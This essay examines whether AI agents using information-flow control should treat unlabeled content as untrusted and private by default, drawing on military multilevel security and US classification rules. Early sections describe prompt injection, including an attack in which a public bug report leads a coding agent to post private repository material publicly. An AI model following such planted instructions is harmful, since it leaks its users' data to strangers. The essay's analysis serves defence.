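# Should AI agents treat unlabeled context as maximally restricted by default?

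## What a missing label means and what a default has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, fetch a web page or send a message. After a user gives it a task, the model requests a tool call, reads the result and requests another, until it has finished the task or has an answer. Every result stays in the model's context, the text it works from, and anything the model writes afterwards may depend on any part of that text.

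Agents of this kind face two well-known risks. An outsider can plant instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them, an attack called prompt injection. An agent can also disclose information to someone who has no right to see it, even without an attack.

One defense against both is information-flow control (IFC), which computer scientists developed decades before language models existed. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for software builders, breaks it into three steps for agents. The system labels all data the agent takes in, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. A label is a tag, kept separate from the content, that records how far to trust the content or who may see it. Ordinary program code checks the labels, so the result does not depend on a model that a cleverly written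 email may already have manipulated.

All of this depends on labels, and most of what an agent reads has none. Perhaps nobody attached one to the email, the file lost its label in an export, or the website has no way to supply one. The system still has to decide whether to allow the next tool call, so it assumes a default label. The cautious choice is to treat unlabeled content as maximally restricted: untrusted, and closed to every reader or to all but the current user. Whether that is a good default is hard to settle, partly because "restricted" covers both whether the content is trusted and who may read it.

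### Trust and secrecy

An integrity label marks whether content is trusted, and only trusted content may steer the agent's actions. A confidentiality label limits who may read the content, either by a secrecy level, such as public or secret, or by a list of allowed readers. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the older research, describe the two as mirror images, since confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources.

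The two labels vary independently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company database search, which returns trusted and confidential results, and a public web search, which returns untrusted and public ones. The paper attaches a separate check to each label. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the request and everything in it derive from trusted content. A tool call that sends information out may go ahead only if every recipient has permission to read that information. IFC researchers use the term "sink" for an operation where such a check takes place.

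An agent that has read untrusted content can still summarize it for its user, but cannot delete files or make payments based on it. Secret content can influence anything the agent does, as long as the agent does not leak it.

Microsoft describes an attack on coding assistants that shows why the difference matters for defaults. A stranger opens an issue (a public bug report or request) in a public code repository, asking for material from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it as a public comment. With labels in place, the issue is labeled untrusted and the private material is labeled private, and a policy stops any agent that has read both from posting in public. An agent that has read only public material can post freely.

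If the issue arrives without a label, the outcome depends on the system's default. If the default is trusted and public, the attack succeeds, because nothing appears to be untrusted. Setting both scales to their maximum, untrusted and private, stops the attack but also blocks an ordinary public reply to a public bug report, because the system treats the report as private. A default of untrusted but public stops the attack and allows the reply, provided the private repository has kept its own label. If the private code had also arrived unlabeled, the same default would have marked it public and the system would have let it leak.

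### Reader lists and the join

When an agent combines several pieces of content, the result needs a label. That label is the join of the inputs' labels, which is at least as restrictive as each of them. A single untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. For reader lists, the join keeps only the people who appear on every list.

Microsoft's example is an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures and has no permission to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco the second. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the label

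{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent may not send its reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on the message, his name would be on both lists and the reply could go out automatically. No one in this story is attacking anyone. The join catches an honest mistake.

In the same example, suppose Priya's message has lost its list. If the system assumes that anyone may read it, the join is {Alex, Marco} and the sales figures may go to Marco. If the system assumes that only Alex may read it, the join is {Alex}, which is correct. But if Marco's message is the one without a list, and the agent has read nothing else, the "only Alex" default prevents the agent from answering Marco automatically, even if its reply only repeats what Marco wrote.

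Taken literally, "maximally restricted" means an empty reader list. Combining data with different reader lists can produce an empty list even without a default. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) describes Bob, who runs his tax data through a program that also draws on the secret database of the firm that supplies it. Only Bob may read the tax data and only the firm may read the database, so nobody may read the intermediate results, and Bob gets his tax form only after the firm agrees to release it. An agent that defaulted to an empty list could likewise read an unlabeled email but couldn't tell its own user what was in it.

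Systems differ on whether an answer to the user needs a check. Costa and colleagues treat it as harmless and do not check it, though they allow for settings where that would be wrong. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a security layer for agents, treats the user as one more recipient whose permission must be verified. Under that design, an empty list of permitted recipients would prevent the agent from answering even the user, so a workable version of "maximally restricted" has to mean "this user only".

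Assuming the worst about unlabeled content is also more often accurate for trust than for secrecy. Costa and colleagues point out that an integrity label can be a list too, in this case of everyone who might have written the content, and that the join merges these lists instead of intersecting them. The strictest integrity label therefore means "anybody could have written this", which is often true of a web page or an email from outside. The strictest secrecy label means "nobody may read this", which is almost never true of a document that the agent has just opened with its user's own password, so applying it by default is usually a deliberate exaggeration.

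### The case for refusing by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic argument for denying access by default. One of the tutorial's eight design principles is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle denies access unless there is a reason to grant it. The tutorial traces the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

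They reason that people soon discover a missing permission, because a legitimate user is refused access, whereas a missing exclusion lets the wrong person in and goes unnoticed in normal use. In a large system, somebody will have overlooked some objects, so it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. Engineers say that a system built this way "fails closed", while one that allows an action when information is missing "fails open".

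This is a good argument, but it is about access to files and applies only partly to labels. A wrong refusal in an access-control system denies the user one file. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that access control restricts the release of information but not its later spread. IFC exists to control that spread, so a wrong default on one file also restricts whatever the agent writes after reading it. The claim that users notice wrong refusals is also weaker for agents. A clerk knows when a file won't open, but the user of an agent that cannot use a source may get a thinner report and never find out why.

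Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat strict defaults as absolute. They count it as a security violation when an intruder prevents an authorized user from accessing information. A strict default gives intruders an easy way to do something similar, since anyone who can get an unlabeled message into a mailbox can restrict the agent that reads it. Another of their eight principles is that protection must be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. They also write that the principles "serve best as warnings", meaning that a design that departs from one deserves careful review but may be acceptable.

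### The rules on offer

A designer who has to choose a rule for missing labels has roughly six options:

- the strictest label: untrusted, and readable by this user only;
- the loosest label: trusted and public;
- something in the middle, such as "internal";
- a label set by the source, so that everything from a given website or folder gets the same one;
- a label from a person, whom the system asks;
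- a label inferred from the content by a program or a model that reads it.

A default can set trust and secrecy separately. Microsoft's FIDES software, for instance, treats unlabeled tool results as untrusted but public. The default can also differ by type of content. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the developer's instructions as trusted and public by default.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, uses a middle setting, though for destinations rather than content. It treats a destination that matches no entry in the configuration as untrusted, but still lets it receive data up to "normal" sensitivity. GitHub's tool server for agents labels data by source. Microsoft reports that it marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This takes little effort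 and is mostly sensible, but it is coarse, because a private repository can contain text pasted in from the web.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a privacy layer for agents in which the person whom a sensitive record concerns can register its permitted readers by hand, or the system can infer them from a contact list or existing access permissions. Inference from the content itself is the most tempting option because it needs nobody's cooperation, but it is weak for deciding what to trust, since the attacker writes the text that the classifier reads.

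Kravchenko and colleagues add a way to postpone the choice. Their system marks the result of an undescribed tool as "Unknown", which they stress is not a rank halfway between trusted and suspicious. The mark travels with the data until a check needs the missing label. A procedure that the operator approved in advance may then fill in the label, up to a fixed ceiling. If no such procedure exists or it fails, the check fails closed. Much unlabeled content never reaches a check that depends on the label, so the system avoids many unnecessary decisions. It also records which source is unresolved, which a plain "untrusted" label would not do. But when a check does need the label, the operator still needs one of the six rules.

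### What a single item is worth

For one unlabeled item on its own, the choice between blocking and allowing comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the item is sensitive, *L* the loss if it leaks, and *C* the cost of blocking it needlessly. Allowing it costs *p·L* on average. Restricting it costs (1 − *p*)*·C*, because the block is needless only when the item was harmless. Restricting is the cheaper course when

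*p·L* > (1 − *p*)*·C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose a leak does 1,000 units of harm and a needless block does 5. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all those below unless a source is named.) The threshold for restricting is then a 5/1,005 chance that an item is sensitive, or about 0.5%, so one sensitive item in every two hundred is enough to justify restricting all of them. This calculation seems to strongly favor the strict default, since a leak often does far more harm than an extra click.

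The calculation somewhat overstates the case for a restrictive default because it counts every sensitive item the system lets through as a leak, when in practice most would have gone to people entitled to see them. Strictly, *p* should be the chance that the item is both sensitive and would be exposed by the action, which may be much smaller.

The same formula works for trust, with *p* as the chance that the item contains an injection that would succeed, but this *p* is harder to estimate. Missing secrecy labels mostly result from neglect, so an organization could sample its unlabeled files, count the sensitive ones and get a usable estimate. But if agents trust unlabeled content, attackers have every reason to send their instructions through whichever channel lacks labels, so a low rate of attacks last year is a poor guide to the rate after they notice. The case for strictness is therefore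 stronger for trust than for secrecy, whatever the exact numbers.

### Why one item is the wrong unit

Agents usually read more than one item. Suppose a share *u* of all items is unlabeled and a task reads *n* items, drawn independently. Under a strict default, one unlabeled item is enough for the join to restrict the whole context, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*.

| Share of items unlabeled | 5 items read | 10 items read | 20 items read |
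|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If a fifth of items are unlabeled, a task that reads ten items ends up restricted 89% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, about 99% of items would need labels.

Unlabeled items are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster. If one old file server never supplies labels, every task that uses it is restricted while other tasks are not, and the overall share of restricted tasks falls somewhere between *u* and the figure in the table. The restrictions then fall most heavily on the people whose work is stored on that server.

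Sabelfeld and Myers use the term label creep for the tendency of labels to grow steadily more restrictive during a computation. They judged that it made systems which track labels at run time too restrictive to be generally useful. The problem is especially severe in language models. In a conventional program, an analyst can often show that one variable never affected another, but a model blends everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies, concedes that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Agent libOS* adopts that assumption as a rule and never drops a label merely because the model seems to have ignored the labeled text. Less restrictive methods are emerging, including one mentioned by Costa and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced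 an answer and then generates the answer again from those alone.

Label creep also changes the calculation for a single item by raising *C*, because a needless block can now stop the rest of the task, including steps unrelated to the item, instead of withholding one email. Suppose *C* rises from 5 to 100 and the context holds two unlabeled items, the average for ten items at *u* = 20%. Restricting is then the better choice only if the chance that at least one of the two is sensitive exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9%. That requires a *p* of about 4.7% for each item, more than nine times the earlier threshold. An organization where 2% of unlabeled files are sensitive would restrict under the first calculation and allow under the second, even though its files and the harm from a leak are the same.

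Dividing the work among several agents helps because each agent's context then holds fewer items. Splitting ten items among five agents gives each context a 36% chance of restriction instead of 89%, but only if the agents don't share their findings, and they usually have to. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that have to communicate, using random tasks of 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls. They marked one call in each task as sensitive, spread the calls over five agents, and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. When messages had to pass through intermediaries, the intermediaries also picked up the label, and this avoidable spread grew with the length of the task.

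In further runs with 20 calls, ten of them sensitive, Gregory and colleagues found that adding agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents. The drawback was more connections to monitor, up to the square of the number of agents in the most tightly linked layouts. No layout eliminated the problem, not even an ideal one in which agents directly exchanged only what the task required. The simulation used no language model and allowed no relabeling, so it shows how labels propagate more than how any real agent behaves.

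Once a context is too restricted for the next step, reading more cannot help, because a join never loosens a label. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for their own system. Either the restricted content has to stay out of the main context from the start, for instance in a separate agent that reads it and returns only a number or a yes or no, or someone with authority has to make an exception. Such an exception is called endorsement when it relabels untrusted content as trusted, and declassification when it lowers a confidentiality label. How much a strict default hinders an agent therefore depends heavily on who is available to supply or change labels and how long that takes.

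## Military multilevel computers: a person must label imported data

Asking a person is one of the longest-used of the six options for a missing label. The US military adopted it for multilevel security, in which a computer holds information at several levels, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and serves people who are not all allowed to see the same information. The designers of these systems ran into label creep long before AI agents existed, and they tried several ways to contain it. Their labels dealt almost entirely with secrecy, so their experience has little bearing on whether an agent should trust what it reads.

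### No read up, no write down

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the US research organization MITRE, wrote down the two rules that most multilevel systems follow. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it. A program running at Secret can therefore read a Confidential file but cannot write to it.

The second rule guards against programs that might leak data, even though the person using them has a Secret clearance and presumably won't. Malicious code hidden in a text editor could copy Secret files into an Unclassified one while the user typed a letter, and the rule prevents this whatever the code does.

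Files can also carry categories, such as a project name, and a reader needs every category on the file as well as a high enough level. Each added category shrinks the group who can read the file. Joining two labels means taking the higher level and the union of the categories, which has the same effect as intersecting two reader lists.

The rules offer little protection for integrity. According to Oracle's documentation for Trusted Solaris 8, a multilevel version of the Solaris operating system, a user who knows the name of a higher-level file can change it without being able to see it, as long as the file's level is no higher than the clearance the user chose at login. The rules allow this because the change doesn't leak any information.

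### Someone has to state the level

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a purchasing standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which revised a 1983 version. Engineers call it the Orange Book, after its cover. It grades systems from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a formally verified design, and requires labels from class B1 upward.

From that class upward, the standard requires a system importing unlabeled data to "request and receive from an authorized user the security level of the data", and to be able to log the event. Suppose an operator loads a tape of unlabeled files from another agency. The system prompts for the level, and an authorized person answers "Secret". The system then imports the files as Secret and can record who answered and when.

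The system fails closed at import, since a person must label the data before it can enter, and there is no default label. After that, the file has an ordinary label and the system treats it like any other file. A strict default, by contrast, lets the data in immediately and restricts what can be done afterwards.

The rule relies heavily on the person because the computer cannot check the label they give. Someone who is unsure has to fall back on the government's rules for classifying documents. The rule also suits systems where people import data occasionally and deliberately. An agent that reads ten items per task, a fifth of them unlabeled, would interrupt each task about twice to ask for a label.

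The Orange Book has a second mechanism that requires a person to make far fewer labeling decisions. It divides devices and communication channels into multilevel and single-level ones. On a multilevel channel, every item must carry its own label. A single-level channel carries no labels, so an authorized user designates one level for everything that arrives on it. Someone must manually switch a channel from one type to the other, and the system can log the change. The *Labeled Security Protection Profile*, which the US National Security Agency published in 1999 to restate the B1 requirements for a newer evaluation scheme, also separated the two kinds of import, so a device set up for unlabeled data could not accept labeled data until someone switched it by hand.

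This is the "label set by the source" option, with the added requirement that an authorized person choose the label. The number of decisions depends on the number of channels, so an office with twelve connected sources and 5,000 incoming messages a day makes twelve decisions once instead of thousands every day. However, a Secret file sent by mistake over an Unclassified line arrives labeled Unclassified, and nothing on the receiving side can detect the mistake.

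### Missing parts and doubtful labels

A label can also arrive incomplete. *Security Labels for Open Systems* (Nazario, 1990), the proceedings of a US government workshop, includes a Department of Energy proposal for labeling network traffic. Every packet had to carry its level. If a packet lacked the separate field for categories and handling instructions, the receiver was to treat it as having none.

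That is the loosest possible default, in a scheme meant for classified data. The rules made it easier to defend, because senders had to include the field whenever a category applied. If they complied, an absent field meant "none" rather than "unknown". A receiving computer could also require certain categories on every packet and reject packets without them. Agents rarely have such an agreement with the people who write to them. An email from outside has no label because its sender has never heard of the scheme, so the missing label doesn't indicate how sensitive the content is.

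At the same workshop, John Woodward of MITRE raised the related problem of data that arrives labeled, but by a less trustworthy machine. A B1 system that handles Confidential and Secret data sends a file marked Confidential to an A1 system, which also holds Top Secret data. Woodward argued that the A1 system must treat the file as Secret to keep its own standard of protection, because the weaker system might have mixed up its two levels.

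Woodward restricts the file by default, but only to the strictest label its source could have produced (Secret), not to the receiver's strictest label (Top Secret). An agent could do the same with an unlabeled file from a shared folder. If everyone who can add files to that folder works in one department, and everyone in that department is allowed to see everything in it, then "this department only" is strict enough.

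Another participant, Gerald Short of the contractor TRW, wanted a special term for data that reaches a site that shouldn't have it. The term would mark information that nobody could send out, or that only the security administrator controlled. Short proposed it for occasional accidents, a much narrower use than marking all unlabeled data.

### System high: one level for everything

The closest military precedent for treating unlabeled content as maximally restricted is called system high. The whole computer operates at the level of the most sensitive data on it. The organization secures the building to that level, clears every user for it, and treats all output as belonging to that level until somebody has reviewed it. Nobody has to decide how to handle an unlabeled file, because every file on the system gets the same treatment.

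Early computers that handled classified data were usually protected by limiting access to the computer room and shielding the equipment against electromagnetic radiation, as Weissman (1969) describes in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*. He observes that this encouraged running jobs one at a time. This approach became hard to sustain once computers served many people at once, with different clearances and on terminals outside the protected room.

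System high saves a great deal of engineering because nobody has to build or verify software that keeps the levels apart, and ordinary programs run unchanged. But an employee who works only on the Unclassified payroll needs a clearance for everything else on the machine, and someone must manually review anything meant for a less cleared reader.

Suppose a system-high machine produces 200 reports a week for outside readers, five of which draw on Secret data. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each harmless report, releasing the other 195 takes 32.5 hours, nearly a full-time job. The labels don't help the reviewer find the five quickly, because the system gave all 200 reports the same top-level label.

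An agent that restricts unlabeled content to "this user only" works on a similar principle, with the user as the only cleared person, but its work crosses the boundary far more often. Hundreds of cleared people at a military site could exchange files all day without a review, whereas an agent that answers its user's email is writing to someone uncleared in every reply.

### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

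The alternative was to let the computer work out the level of each new file. An early example is ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that System Development Corporation built for an IBM 360 in the late 1960s. Each file had one of four levels and up to sixteen categories. Each job (one user's session) had an upper limit, the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's, so a user cleared for Top Secret got a Secret job at a Secret terminal.

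Within that limit, the system kept a running record of what the job had opened. If *a* and *c* are the level and categories of the file opened at step *e*, the record changes as follows:

*A*(*e*) = max(*A*(*e* − 1), *a*)

*C*(*e*) = *C*(*e* − 1) ∪ *c*

The record starts at the lowest level with no categories. Any new file the job creates gets the current values of *A* and *C*. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. An agent's context label is calculated the same way.

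The scheme's labels also creep upward in the same way. Suppose a user opens an Unclassified phone list and saves a copy, which is Unclassified. If the user then opens a Secret report and saves a second copy of the phone list, that copy is Secret, although the two copies are identical. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "rarely underclassifies" and tends to overclassify files created late in a job. He presented it as a compromise between operations staff, who feared too many overclassified files, and security officers, who feared too many underclassified ones.

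ADEPT-50 gave users some ways to limit the damage. The system printed the current mark on the terminal about every hundred lines. A user could lower the job's upper limit, but not below the current mark, which kept the job from opening anything more sensitive and contaminating later files. A file's owner could also change its access settings afterwards, and the system could log the change. The first two measures would also work well for agents. A user who wants a report to stay shareable could set the limit at the start and have the agent skip any source above it.

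ADEPT-50 also had defaults for missing information about users, but they were inconsistent. Administrators entered each user's details on punched cards. A user with no clearance card got the lowest clearance, Unclassified, but a user with no terminal card could use every terminal, and a user with no password card needed no password. Weissman explained that the defaults gave the lowest clearance while keeping access convenient. The strict default applied to clearance, where a mistake would have exposed classified files directly. Strict defaults for terminals and passwords would have locked people out.

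Weissman reports that security took about 5% of the effort of designing, writing and checking the system, and normally used 1% or 2% of processor time. The security log also revealed ways to make the system faster, so the controls may have added no processor time overall, or even saved some. The hardest part of setting up the controls was getting computer operators to prepare and handle the cards correctly.

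Those figures omit the time people lose to overclassified files, which matters most when choosing a default. Weissman doesn't count such files or estimate how long owners spent relabeling them. The Defense Department had not approved ADEPT-50 for classified data when Weissman wrote, so there was little relevant experience to report. Sabelfeld and Myers judged run-time tracking more harshly in 2003, but they were looking back and specialized in a competing approach, and records from the time contain little evidence that could confirm or refute their judgment.

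### A second label for the data itself

In the 1980s MITRE and the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a different remedy, the compartmented mode workstation, a computer for intelligence analysts. Analysts combine material from many sources, and their reports are useful only if other people can read them.

Woodward (1990) described problems with giving each file a single label. The label on an analyst's session was fixed, so the analyst had to guess the right level for a report before writing it. Guessing too low left some of the sources unreadable, while guessing too high produced an overclassified report that somebody had to downgrade before it was useful. The correct label was hard to work out if the report drew on many sources. Copying could raise the level too, since a program running at Secret that copied a Confidential file produced a Secret file.

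Exceptions to a marking were even harder to handle. US intelligence documents often carry the marking NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals from reading them, but the originator can make an exception for a particular person. Suppose a system treats NOFORN as a category that only US citizens hold, and an originator wants to show one document to one foreign colleague. Removing the category from the document would open it to every foreigner with sufficient clearance, while giving the colleague the category would remove that barrier to all other NOFORN documents. Woodward considered creating a separate category for each exception, but administrators would have had to keep track of them all and might have run out of categories. He also expected that people who found switching labels inconvenient would work at the NOFORN level all the time.

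The workstation's designers therefore gave each file two labels. The sensitivity label was fixed and controlled access, following the usual rules. The information label described the data actually in the file and "floated", meaning that it began low and rose as more sensitive data flowed in. When a Secret program copied a Confidential file, the copy had a sensitivity label of Secret and an information label of Confidential. The system still protected the copy as Secret, but anyone deciding whether to release it could see that nothing above Confidential had gone into it. Oracle's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (2017) confirms that information labels could also hold markings such as NOFORN, which sensitivity labels could not.

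An agent could likewise enforce "this user only" on an unlabeled file while separately recording where the file came from. However, the floating label did not widen access by itself, since someone with authority still had to approve a release. It was also subject to label creep.

### Mailboxes and print queues

Both labels applied to whole files, which caused trouble for everyday software. *Fine Grained Labeling*, a MITRE report (Picciotto and Vukelich, 1991), gives mail as an example. A mail system may keep messages of different levels in one file. The file's single label has to cover the most sensitive message, so the rest become just as hard to read. Print queues had the same problem.

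Vendors responded with hidden directories, which keep a separate copy of a folder for each level under the same name. Picciotto and Vukelich considered this inelegant because it solved only the problem of clashing names. Other developers wrote applications that labeled each message or paragraph themselves. These applications needed some of the most powerful privileges on the system, duplicated one another's security code and probably couldn't interpret one another's labels. Because ordinary programs could still open the files, the system still had to protect each file at its high-water mark.

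Their solution was a prototype that could label every byte of a file separately. They report that it needed relatively few changes to the operating system, but they did not study its effect on application speed. They were arguing for their own design, so their complaints about the alternatives deserve some caution. The workarounds are better evidence, because vendors would be unlikely to have built them if file-level labels had been good enough for mail and printing.

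### Trusted Solaris drops the floating label

Trusted Solaris supported both sensitivity labels and information labels until version 7, which dropped information labels. According to Oracle, the new version read any information label from an older system as ADMIN_LOW, the lowest label. This permissive default did not expose any files, because access depended only on the sensitivity label. Printed pages, however, now showed the sensitivity label, so a Confidential document printed from a Secret session was marked Secret. Information labels were meant to prevent this kind of overclassification.

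Oracle's guide gives no reason for the change. Complexity is a plausible reason, since floating labels required their own privileges and audit events, which the change made unnecessary. Weak demand outside the intelligence agencies is another possibility. No document supports either explanation, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that floating labels failed in use.

Trusted Extensions, the successor to Trusted Solaris, moved further away from labeling individual items. Oracle describes its main innovation as labeled zones, which are isolated compartments within one operating system. An administrator gives each zone a label, and work done in the zone takes place at that level. Nobody has to choose a label for each new file, because the administrator already chose one when setting up the zone.

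## Government classification: what officials do when in doubt

When a military computer prompts an authorized person for the level of an unlabeled file, that person has to apply the government's classification rules. US presidents set those rules by executive order, and five orders since 1978 have differed on whether officials should favor secrecy or openness when in doubt. Their history is a kind of large-scale trial of default labels, but a poor one, because wars and new counting methods often coincided with the new rules and because it covers only secrecy.

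Officials classify information in two ways. Original classification is the first decision that something needs protection. Only officials with written authority may make it, and they must judge that disclosure could damage national security. Everyone else with a clearance does derivative classification when they reuse secrets in a new document. They copy the marking from the source or follow a classification guide, which lists what counts as secret on a given subject. The instructions about doubt are meant for original classification.

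### Five orders

Jimmy Carter told officials to resolve reasonable doubt in favor of openness in *Executive Order 12065* (White House, 1978). Ronald Reagan instead told them to protect the information temporarily in *National Security Information* (Executive Order 12356; White House, 1982). Bill Clinton returned to openness in *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995). George W. Bush amended Clinton's order through Executive Order 13292, and the amended text, *Executive Order 12958* (White House, 2003), does not address doubt. Barack Obama restored Clinton's rule in *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009).

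| Order | Unsure whether to classify | Unsure which level |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 | Do not classify | Use the less restrictive level |
| Reagan, 1982 | Protect as if classified; decide within 30 days | Protect at the higher level; decide within 30 days |
| Clinton, 1995 | Do not classify | Use the lower level |
| Bush, 2003 | No instruction | No instruction |
| Obama, 2009 | Do not classify | Use the lower level |

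Under Carter's order, officials were not to classify information if they had "reasonable" doubt. Clinton's and Obama's orders required "significant" doubt, so an official with a mild doubt could still classify.

Obama's rule was apparently still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, cited his order as the governing one in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) mentions no replacement, although that advisory board has made overclassification one of its priorities.

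Reagan's rule is the closest to a strict default. Newspapers called it a presumption of secrecy. Gerald Schroeder, a Justice Department lawyer, disputed that description in *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (1982), which he prepared with the oversight office. He quoted the office's director, who summarized the rule as "when in doubt, find out." Schroeder argued that a wrongful disclosure is irreversible, while wrongful protection only briefly delays a release.

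That is the usual argument for failing closed, with a deadline added to limit the harm from mistakes. It is persuasive only if officials meet the deadline. The clause requires an authorized official to decide within 30 days but specifies no consequence for missing the deadline, so a document that nobody reviews could stay protected indefinitely.

Two lawyers, Goodale and Martin (1982), predicted in the newspaper article *Will They Classify Even the Alphabet?* that officials would keep almost everything secret, and that this excessive secrecy would breed contempt for the classification stamp and encourage leaks. If they were right about the contempt, a strict default also weakens the labels that people assigned carefully.

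The permissive orders also had a protective rule, which applied to employees without authority to classify. Under all five orders, such an employee who believes that new information should be classified must protect it and send it to an agency that can classify it, which has 30 days to decide. What people must do when in doubt therefore depends on whether they have the authority to decide. An AI agent that may not assign labels is in the same position as this employee, which is some support for having it protect information first and ask afterwards.

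But the employee needs a reason to think the information is sensitive, and none of the orders counts a missing label as one. The nearest provision, in the Reagan, Clinton and Bush orders, covers documents that have a classification level but lack some other required marking, such as the classifier's name. Those documents stay at that level. A document that nobody has classified is unclassified, even under an order with a strict rule for doubtful cases.

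### Did the rule change behavior?

The oversight office began counting classification decisions in 1979. If the instructions had much effect, the number of original decisions should have risen under Reagan's rule and fallen under Clinton's.

Classification decisions fell in Reagan's first year, by 18%, or almost 200,000, compared with any of the previous three years, according to a March 1984 White House statement (Reagan Library, 1984). The number of people with authority to classify was also falling, which may have contributed. The office's director had told Schroeder that world affairs affected the number of decisions more than the rules did. His example was a rise of about 10% between 1979 and 1980, which he attributed largely to the Iranian hostage crisis.

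The count later fell fifteenfold while Reagan's rule stayed the same. Agencies reported 2,508,693 original decisions in the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1988 Report to the President* and 167,840 in its *Fiscal Year 1995 Report to the President*, the last report under that order. The end of the Cold War and cuts in government staff explain part of the fall. Since the count could fall this far without a change in the rule, a further fall after 1995 is weak evidence that Clinton's rule reduced classification.

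The office's *1996 Report to the President* (1997) recorded 105,163 original decisions, a further fall of 37% in a year. The CIA accounted for 89% of the government's reduction. It had reported 55,822 original decisions the year before and now reported one, the reissue of its classification guide, because its staff had switched to classifying derivatively from the guide. Without the CIA, the total fell by only 6%.

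Derivative decisions rose 67% in the same year, to 5.7 million, but this figure is also hard to interpret. The CIA had included internal email in its sample for the first time, and its system automatically marked a message Confidential if the sender or any recipient was an employee whose link to the agency was secret, whatever the message was about. The army was sending troops to Bosnia, which added plans and intelligence to the count. The FBI had stopped counting copies of its letters, which lowered the total. A year later, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 1997 Report to the President*, original decisions were back up to 158,788 under the same permissive rule.

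The effect of Bush removing the instruction is just as hard to assess. Original classification decisions rose about 8%, from 217,288 in the office's *2002 Report to the President* (the difference between two published totals) to 234,052 in its *Report to the President 2003*. But the removal took effect halfway through the fiscal year, in the same month as the invasion of Iraq.

After Obama restored the permissive rule, original classification decisions fell sharply. By 2012 they were at their lowest since 1996, according to *Executive Office Reports that Classification Is Declining*, from the watchdog group POGO. They fell further, to 39,240 in 2016, according to the office's report, as reproduced by Price (2017) in *National Archives*. The count rose to 58,501 in 2017, the last year of the series. Lauren Harper explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification.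 Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) that the office stopped publishing government-wide totals because agencies' data were so poor.

The instructions could easily have had a modest effect that the record doesn't show, because the counts moved much more for other reasons. But a doubt rule might matter little because most classification involves no doubt. In 2016 agencies reported about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one. In a derivative decision, an analyst who quotes a Secret report marks the new document Secret and has no doubt to resolve.

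In derivative classification, officials compute the join by hand, giving a new document the highest level of the classified information it draws on. They treat duration the same way. Under the Reagan and Bush executive orders, a document with several classified sources takes the longest period of classification among them. One overcautious original decision can therefore restrict hundreds of later documents, even if each is marked correctly.

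To limit this spread, the orders require authors to mark which portions of a document are classified, so that others can safely reuse the rest. When only a small part of a document was classified, Clinton's order also told officials to put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable, leaving the main document unclassified. An agent gets the same benefit only if it keeps the restricted source out of its main context.

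### How much is overclassified?

No reliable figure exists for the share of classified information that should be unclassified. The oversight office has checked samples of documents, but mostly for errors of any kind. Its *FY 1992 Report to the President* records 2,878 discrepancies in 10,933 documents, an error rate of 26%.

In fiscal 2024 the office's inspectors visited five agencies, reviewed 161 documents and found errors in 34% of them. They did look for excessive classification, but the most common fault was a missing list of sources in documents that cited "multiple sources", so the 34% can't be used as a rate of overclassification. The missing lists do show how labels persist. Without a record of the content's provenance, a reader can't tell which source made a document Secret and cannot easily check whether it still needs to be.

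The same inspectors found faults in eight of nine classification guides. At one agency, none of the employees they interviewed used the guide or knew it existed.

To get better evidence, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, signed in October 2010, which required agencies' internal auditors, called inspectors general, to evaluate classification in 2013 and again in 2016. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the act. For the first round, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a small sample of documents and found no sign of widespread misclassification, but did find some unclassified information marked as classified and officials who persistently misunderstood the process. These findings are milder than the usual complaints about overclassification, but a small sample from one department can't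 show whether those complaints are right.

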